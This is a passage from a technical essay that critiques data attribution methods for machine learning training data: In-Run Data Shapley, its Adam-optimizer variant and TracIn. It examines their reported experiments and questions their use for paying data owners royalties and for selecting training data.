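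The appendix suggests another reading, in which $m_t$ and $v_t$ are what the averages would be if $z$ were the only example in the batch. Each example then has its own score, but the scores still don't sum to the batch's payoff. In the regression example, both readings give each of the two examples 0.2, a total of 0.4, although the batch's payoff was only 0.2.

The theorem therefore does not give a Shapley value for batches. The linear gradient term in the appendix can serve as one under the fixed-state assumption, once it is multiplied by the missing factor of $1/b$.

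### What the reported correlations compare

Ding and colleagues report several correlations as evidence that scores depend on the optimizer, but the experiments behind them differ:

| Correlation | Compared quantities |
|---|---|
| 0.058 | Retraining-based Shapley values under plain descent and under Adam |
| About 0.11 | Plain-descent scores and "true contributions under Adam", according to the abstract |
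| 0.843 | Plain-descent scores and the loss changes from actual one-step Adam updates, in one run |
| 0.999 | Adam-aware scores and the same one-step loss changes |
| 0.980 | The fast approximation and the full Adam-aware formula |

The lowest correlation, 0.058, may be weak evidence that the optimizer matters. Ding and colleagues estimated both sets of Shapley values by sampling random orders and retraining. If each set consisted mostly of noise, the two would be almost uncorrelated even if the true values were identical. A control would estimate the values twice with Adam, using different random seeds, and correlate the two sets. Ding and colleagues report no such control, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the optimizer from sampling noise. This noise can be severe. Wang and colleagues blame it for the poor results of retraining-based methods in their wrong-label test, where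 each method had 1,000 training runs.

The 0.11 in the abstract of *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* probably comes from a scatter plot that the paper describes in two different ways. According to the caption, the plot compares plain gradient descent scores with true utility when Adam trains the model. According to the main text, it compares scores from two independent runs, one with Adam and one with plain gradient descent. Scores from separate runs can differ for other reasons, such as data order, so the second design would also need a control in which both runs use the same optimizer.

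The correlation of 0.843 is the best evidence about the plain-descent proxy, because it compares the proxy's scores with Adam's actual effect within one run. The introduction gives 0.74 for what seems to be the same comparison. The proxy is clearly worse than the Adam-aware score but still useful. When Ding and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.001, the Adam-aware correlation stayed above 0.96, while the proxy's was lower and unstable.

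If the one-step updates each used a single example, as the formulas suggest, the correlation of 0.999 mainly confirms that the Taylor approximation of the test loss is accurate for such a step. It provides no evidence about how to divide a batch's joint step among its examples.

The fast approximation is also less accurate early in training, when the current batch makes up more of the denominator. For 50 examples from the first ten steps, its correlation with the full formula was 0.75.

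### Retrieval, pruning and speed

Ding and colleagues also tested the scores on practical tasks. They trained DistilGPT-2, a small language model, on 10,000 lines of Wikipedia text and had another model rewrite some of the training texts. The table shows the average rank of the original text among about 1,000 candidates, where 1 is best.

| Test text | Adam-aware scores | Plain-descent scores | Influence functions | Keyword search (BM25) |
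|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial copy | 3.4 | 166.4 | 140.8 | 1.0 |
| Light paraphrase | 6.6 | 150.0 | 151.8 | 1.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 96.6 | 192.6 | 152.6 | 169.8 |
| Related topic | 69.4 | 233.0 | 150.4 | 328.4 |

The Adam-aware scores did far better than the plain-descent ones, but the plain-descent results are suspiciously poor. Wang and colleagues used the same plain-descent formula on a GPT-2 model trained with AdamW. Given either a partial copy or a paraphrase of a training text, it ranked the original first among 320,000 texts. The formula alone therefore can't explain the plain-descent scores' average rank of 166 among 1,000. The short training run, or another detail of the setup, probably accounts for much of the gap.

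In a pruning test, they trained DistilBERT on 5,000 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labeled as positive or negative. They removed the lowest-scoring sentences, the highest-scoring ones or a random selection, and retrained. The table gives accuracy on 872 validation sentences, averaged over three seeds.

| Optimizer and share removed | Lowest scores removed | Random removal | Highest scores removed |
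|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 10% | 0.8876 | 0.8704 | 0.8555 |
| AdamW, 20% | 0.8716 | 0.8681 | 0.8612 |
| AdamW, 30% | 0.8681 | 0.8601 | 0.8498 |
| Plain descent with momentum, 10% | 0.8392 | 0.8131 | 0.8119 |
| Plain descent with momentum, 20% | 0.8228 | 0.7706 | 0.7649 |
| Plain descent with momentum, 30% | 0.7117 | 0.6760 | 0.6383 |

The order is as hoped for both optimizers. Ding and colleagues also read the table as evidence that plain-descent scores are a poor guide for Adam, but each half of the table uses the same optimizer for scoring and training. The table doesn't include a model trained with AdamW on data pruned by plain-descent scores. Random removal also did worse in the bottom half, so the lower accuracies there mostly reflect that plain descent trained this model less well.

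The plain-descent scores beat random removal by more than the AdamW scores did. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences gave validation accuracy 5.2 percentage points higher than random removal under plain descent and 0.35 points higher (about three of the 872 validation sentences) under AdamW. In another test, removing the lowest-scoring 20% of DistilGPT-2's training data led to a lower validation loss than random removal, but that test had no plain-descent scores for comparison.

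The speed results are more convincing. On GPT-2 Small with a batch of 16, the fast method processed 87.9 examples per second, against 92.4 for ordinary AdamW training, and used almost no extra memory. Calculating a separate Adam update for every example reduced the speed to 25.6 examples per second and increased peak memory from 5.2 to 13.0 gigabytes.

### Additivity as an assumption

Plain gradient descent sums the examples' gradients, so its update is additive across examples. With Adam, the scores are additive only if we assume its denominator is fixed. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they restore additivity by redefining the utility. Fan and colleagues warn that additive scores for a frozen optimizer do not exactly attribute the real update.

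Treating Adam's denominator as fixed is reasonable for a single step late in training. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, the current batch supplies only 0.1% of the average in the denominator, though with Wang and colleagues' value of 0.95 it supplies 5%. Early in training the assumption can fail badly. At the first step of the regression example, freezing the denominator at its actual value gives the two training examples 0.067 and 0.133, while their Shapley values without the assumption are 0.1 each. Both pairs sum to 0.2.

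Good results in data selection do not show that the assumption holds. Fan and colleagues selected data for small language models during training, using scores matched to different optimizers. The AdamW scores worked best for models trained with AdamW, but also for models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer that transforms whole weight matrices. Even plain-descent scores beat the Muon scores on the Muon-trained models. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and the Muon scores were a rough approximation.

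In the exact Adam step, the examples interact even to first order, and the Shapley value was designed to handle such interactions. Freezing the denominator also removes them, so every semivalue again gives the same weighted dot product.

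## Using the scores to pay data owners and to select data

Wang and colleagues propose using In-Run Data Shapley mainly to decide how much AI developers should pay the owners of training data and to identify which data is worth training on. Payment relies heavily on the Shapley name, because an owner who disputes a royalty will want to know why the formula is fair. Data selection relies on it less, because one can train a model on the selected data and measure the result.

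### The case for paying by Shapley value

Wang and colleagues begin their paper with lawsuits over training data and the need to compensate its creators. Applied to royalties, their argument from the uniqueness of the Shapley value runs as follows:

1. The Shapley value is the only fair way to divide a payoff among the players who earned it.
2. In-run scores are Shapley values.
3. In-run scores are therefore fair shares.

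In-run scores are Shapley values only of the one-step games, or of a linear approximation to them. The Shapley axioms therefore justify using the scores to divide royalties only if these games describe what a royalty should divide, which the axioms can't establish.

Researchers ran into the same difficulty when they used the Shapley value to explain a prediction by its input features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, by Sundararajan and Najmi, points out that there are several ways to turn a model into a game and that they give different answers, "rendering the uniqueness result inapplicable". Sundararajan also co-wrote the TracIn paper.

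The linearity axiom has critics too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites game theorists who called the axiom's additive part "mathematically convenient", and notes that the sum of two games often means little. For royalties, a sum over generated songs is easy to interpret, because a developer who owes money for two songs owes the total. But In-Run Data Shapley also adds up games over training steps, and that interpretation doesn't apply there because training steps aren't bought or sold.

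### Which game a royalty should divide

The royalty scheme that the In-Run paper cites uses a different game. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, treat the copyright owners as the players. For a generated work $x$, the payoff of a group $S$ of owners is

$$v(S) = \log \frac{p_S(x)}{p_\emptyset(x)}$$

where $p_S(x)$ is the probability that a model trained on the data of the owners in $S$ would produce $x$, and $p_\emptyset(x)$ is the same probability for a model trained only on public-domain data. Each owner's royalty share is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all the owners' values, with negative values set to zero.

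Calculating these shares requires retraining, which is feasible when there are only a handful of owners. In one test, Wang, Deng and colleagues treated five parts of the Pile as if each had a different owner and fine-tuned a small language model on different combinations of them. For a medical abstract, the collection of PubMed abstracts had the highest value. EuroParl, which contains a lot of foreign-language text, had a negative value.

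They suggest In-Run Data Shapley to reduce computation, but it would also change the payoff used to divide the royalty. Their payoff averages over the randomness of training, whereas the in-run payoff depends on one particular run. Suppose the identical examples $a$ and $b$ from the one-parameter model belong to two owners who share a royalty of $100. Retraining-based Shapley values give each owner $50. In-run scores give $80 to the owner of $a$, which the run used first, and $20 to the owner of $b$. Both divisions are based on Shapley values, so the owners can't settle a dispute by appealing to the axioms.

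The switch to first-order in-run scores also weakens Wang, Deng and colleagues' reason for preferring the Shapley value to leave-one-out. They argue that leave-one-out ignores interactions, so two owners with nearly identical data could both receive almost nothing. First-order in-run scores ignore interactions too. Both owners would still receive payment under these scores because the run trained on both texts and each step lowered the loss. Garima and colleagues made the same argument for TracIn.

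Efficiency also matters less for royalties than for dividing up a loss reduction. Nobody knows how much revenue each group of owners would have earned, so the scheme substitutes log-probabilities and then converts the scores to percentages. Any list of positive scores can be rescaled to add up to 100%, whether or not they satisfy efficiency. Wang, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency "loses meaning when considering ratios" and suggest that other semivalues might work as well. Without efficiency, the axioms no longer single out the Shapley value.

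Some royalty proposals don't use the Shapley value. In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) propose paying musicians according to the removal effect of their recordings, which they estimate with TRAK and a version of influence functions. In their economic simulations, the design of the payment rule strongly affected how concentrated musicians' incomes were. They regard the design as a setting that platforms can adjust, which seems more realistic than trying to derive the rule mathematically. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) also uses removal, describing the value of a training example as the fall in an output's likelihood when the example is removed.

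Recent papers still tend to present fairness as a property of the Shapley value itself, regardless of the game whose payoff it divides. *AME* (2026), which proposes a way to pay contributors to generative AI, calls the Shapley value the "gold standard" for its "axiomatic fairness". *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* also uses the phrase "gold standard", then calculates scores from one-step payoffs. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) justifies payments by the same four axioms but estimates the values by retraining a proxy model on subsets of the data sources. With this retraining method, the symmetry axiom does apply to two sources with identical data, apart from sampling noise.

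*Compensation Design* (2026) reports that Parallel, a startup that builds a search engine for AI agents, recently launched Index, a product that pays publishers when agents use their work. Index sets the payments by estimating each source's Shapley value. It divides the value an agent gets from its sources among those sources, so it provides no evidence about payments for training data.

### The same payment under the name TracIn

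An owner would receive the same amount if the developer described the first-order score as a TracIn sum. The developer might tell the owner, "Each time we trained on your text, we estimated how much that step improved the model's prediction of this output. Your score is the total." This is a reasonable basis for payment, and an owner might accept it. But the explanation also makes the weak points easy to see. The owner could ask why the payment depends on when the developer trained on the text, or whether the estimate reflects the optimizer the developer actually used.

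A developer using the Shapley description would say that the score is the only division that satisfies four fairness axioms, which makes the same questions sound settled. Many owners would probably take the symmetry axiom to mean equal pay for equal data, which in-run scores do not guarantee.

The Shapley description better explains why the developer divided the effect of a batch in this way, but an owner with thousands of texts scattered across a training run has little reason to worry about how each batch of 16 was divided.

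First-order in-run scores are additive, so an owner's total is the sum of the scores of its texts, and merging or splitting collections doesn't change the combined total. Wang, Deng and colleagues worry that owners could regroup their data in this way to get a larger share. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) demonstrates the problem on their scheme by splitting the logo images of two brands into smaller groups, and proposes a corrected share.

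This protection disappears if the scheme sets negative totals to zero. An owner with one text that scores 0.5 and another that scores −0.2 has a total of 0.3. The owner could raise its paid score to 0.5 by moving the harmful text to a separate company, whose total would count as zero.

Paying owners by these scores would also encourage them to submit duplicates. Suppose two owners have equally useful texts and the learning rate is small. They would split a royalty evenly, but an owner who got the developer to train on its text twice would receive about two thirds. The scores would still be a correct record of the run, because the model does learn from both copies. Wang, Deng and colleagues say that copying can inflate shares in their retraining-based scheme as well.

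### Paying the same owners for every output

Payments based on gradient scores may also go to many of the same owners whatever the model generates. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four music models on 30,000 ten-second clips and generated 480 pieces with each. They scored every clip against every piece with several attribution methods, including TracIn with four checkpoints. They divided each standardized score into a part that is the same for all 480 pieces, a part shared by a group of pieces, and a part specific to one piece. The table shows the share of score variance from the part common to all pieces, which would be about 0.2% by chance.

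| Model | TracIn | Dot product, final checkpoint | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-S | 13.5% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| MusicGen-L | 13.9% | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| InspireMusic-Base | 45.4% | 36.0% | 4.2% |
| InspireMusic-1.5B | 65.1% | 40.3% | 3.6% |

TracIn had the largest common part in every model. The common part of its scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.90 with how well a clip's gradient lined up with the average direction of the generated pieces' gradients. Its rank correlation with gradient size was at most 0.32, so the usual explanation, that some training examples have very large gradients, explained little here.

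The common part seems to reflect a real contribution. When Han and colleagues removed the 10% of clips with the highest common scores and retrained, the generated pieces became less likely under the retrained model than when they removed random clips. They tested this with the final-checkpoint dot product and TRAK, but not with TracIn.

The remaining question is whether a clip that made the model better at music in general should earn money from every song or receive a single payment for its contribution to the model. Han and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately so that people can decide. The Shapley axioms don't settle this, because they hold whether or not the payoff includes general ability.

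### The paraphrase experiment

Wang and colleagues support their case for royalties with an experiment on rewritten texts. They took three training texts: a Wikipedia passage about a Malaysian band, a CNN article on Barack Obama's election and a Princeton web page about the chemists Haber and Bosch. For each one, GPT-4 wrote four new texts, progressively less similar to the original. The researchers used each new text as the test example and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best.

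| New text | Keyword search (BM25) | Influence functions | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains part of the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 1.6 | 39.3 | 32.3 | 32 |
| Similar topic | 20,917.3 | 292 | 145.6 | 141.6 |

For a text on a similar topic, the original still ranked in the top 0.05%, although keyword search no longer found it. Wang and colleagues conclude that training data contributes to outputs that don't resemble it, and that its owners should receive royalties for those outputs.

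The experiment shows that gradient scores can detect more than shared words. It is much less useful for deciding how much to pay anyone, because a text's rank doesn't determine its share of the payment. Wang and colleagues show that most scores are close to zero and a few are much higher, so a text ranked 146th might be owed a noticeable sum or almost nothing.

The "similar topic" texts also resemble the originals in more than topic. GPT-4 wrote each one in the same conversation in which it had rewritten the original. The CNN article opens with the morning after Obama's win and a New York Times headline. Its counterpart, about the legalization of same-sex marriage, also opens with the morning after the court's decision and a New York Times headline. Shared structure and style may therefore explain some of the high ranking.

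The gap between 145.6 and 292 is weak evidence that in-run scores beat influence functions, because it comes from only three source texts with no measure of spread. The result also doesn't depend on the Shapley axioms. The first-order column is a TracIn sum, so it would support a royalty based on TracIn equally well.

### Removing harmful texts from the Pile

To test data selection, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps on a random part of the Pile and scored every text the run used, with the Pile's validation set as the test data. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. Wang and colleagues removed the texts with negative scores and trained a new model on the rest with the same settings. The new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original run, whether they filtered by first- or second-order scores. A larger model, Pythia-410M,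 also learned faster after filtering.

Some of the removed texts were clearly junk, such as pages of blank space, long strings of meaningless digits and garbled symbols. Others looked normal, and Wang and colleagues suggest these scored badly because they differed from the validation data. If so, the filter partly selects for text that resembles the validation set, which helps only if that set represents the model's intended use.

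This is good evidence that the scores can improve a training set, but the comparisons are limited. The only other method tested was influence functions, which did slightly worse. The experiment didn't include TracIn with saved checkpoints, so it can't show whether scoring at every step was worth the extra work. It also didn't include a simple filter, such as one that deletes blank or repetitive pages, which might have produced part of the gain with almost no computation.

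The filter also uses scores from a single run, contrary to the paper's advice for judging data quality. A text may score slightly below zero because training reached it at an unhelpful moment. Averaging the scores over several runs with different data orders would be a fairer test of the text itself.

### Choosing a small subset

Picking the best examples is harder than removing the worst. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them mislabeled, and trained a network on only the highest-scoring 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The table gives the test accuracy for some of the methods, averaged over three runs.

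| Method | 20% kept | 40% kept | 60% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.350 | 0.461 | 0.525 | 0.559 |
| First-order In-Run Shapley | 0.344 | 0.472 | 0.541 | 0.580 |
| Second-order In-Run Shapley | 0.342 | 0.473 | 0.544 | 0.580 |
| LESS | 0.314 | 0.460 | 0.541 | 0.582 |
| Influence functions | 0.320 | 0.450 | 0.530 | 0.580 |
| Retraining-based Data Shapley | 0.317 | 0.468 | 0.527 | 0.570 |
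| KNN-Shapley | 0.354 | 0.478 | 0.525 | 0.563 |

When the network trained on only 20% of the images, every method except KNN-Shapley did worse than random choice. The differences from random choice were smaller than the variation between runs for both KNN-Shapley and the in-run scores. With 80% of the images, most methods clearly beat random choice, probably because they could leave out many of the mislabeled images without losing much variety. The same pattern appears in the film-review test with Adam, where removing the worst 10% to 30% of the sentences helped.

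LESS, which uses saved checkpoints, matched the per-step in-run scores when 60% or 80% of the images were kept for training. This is the closest Wang and colleagues come to comparing checkpoint and per-step scores for data selection.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang et al., 2024) explains why data with high Shapley values may not form a good subset. Suppose three clients hold data, and a model's performance depends on how many of three equally important sources, A, B and C, its training data covers. If each client holds a different source, any two clients cover two thirds of the sources. If clients 1 and 2 both hold A and B, and client 3 holds C, then clients 1 and 3 cover all the sources, while clients 1 and 2 cover only two thirds. Every client has a Shapley value of one third in both cases, so a buyer can't tell from the scores alone which pair to choose.

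They prove a general version of this. For any list of Shapley values and any two subsets, one payoff function with those values makes the first subset better and another makes the second better. Choosing between subsets by their Shapley values can therefore be no better than guessing unless we know something about the payoff function. The result also covers leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value.

Shapley values do work for some payoffs. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that picking the examples with the highest values gives the best subset of every size if the payoff has the form

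$$v(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)$$

where each example has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ is an increasing function. They also prove that Shapley values correctly separate good data from bad if replacing a bad example with a good one never hurts. Their experiments with logistic regression fit this. On clean datasets, the subsets that Data Shapley chose were about as good as random ones. On datasets with many wrong labels, they came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

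The first-order in-run payoff has the required form, with $f$ as the identity function and the scores as the weights, so the objection doesn't apply to first-order scores in their own game. But this guarantees very little, only that the $k$ highest scores have the largest sum of any $k$ scores.

Selecting data requires knowing how well a model will do after training on the subset, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In the earlier batch with two copies, $a$ and $b$, and a different example $c$, all three had a first-order score of 0.5, so every pair has the same total. But a step on $a$ and $c$ would lower the test loss by 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a step on $a$ and $b$. Adding up individual scores can't account for the benefit of variety, which may be why the in-run scores did no better than random choice with the smallest subsets.

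As a remedy, Tian and colleagues calculate a separate Shapley value for each validation example instead of one total. They choose training data step by step, giving less and less credit for further help with a validation example that the chosen data already handles well. This avoids filling the subset with near-duplicates or images of a single class.

NASH accepts any fast approximation of the Shapley value, so per-example gradient dot products could serve as its input. It gives up the simple sum over validation examples that the linearity axiom allows. That sum makes royalties easy to add up, but it doesn't show which part of the task each training example helps with.
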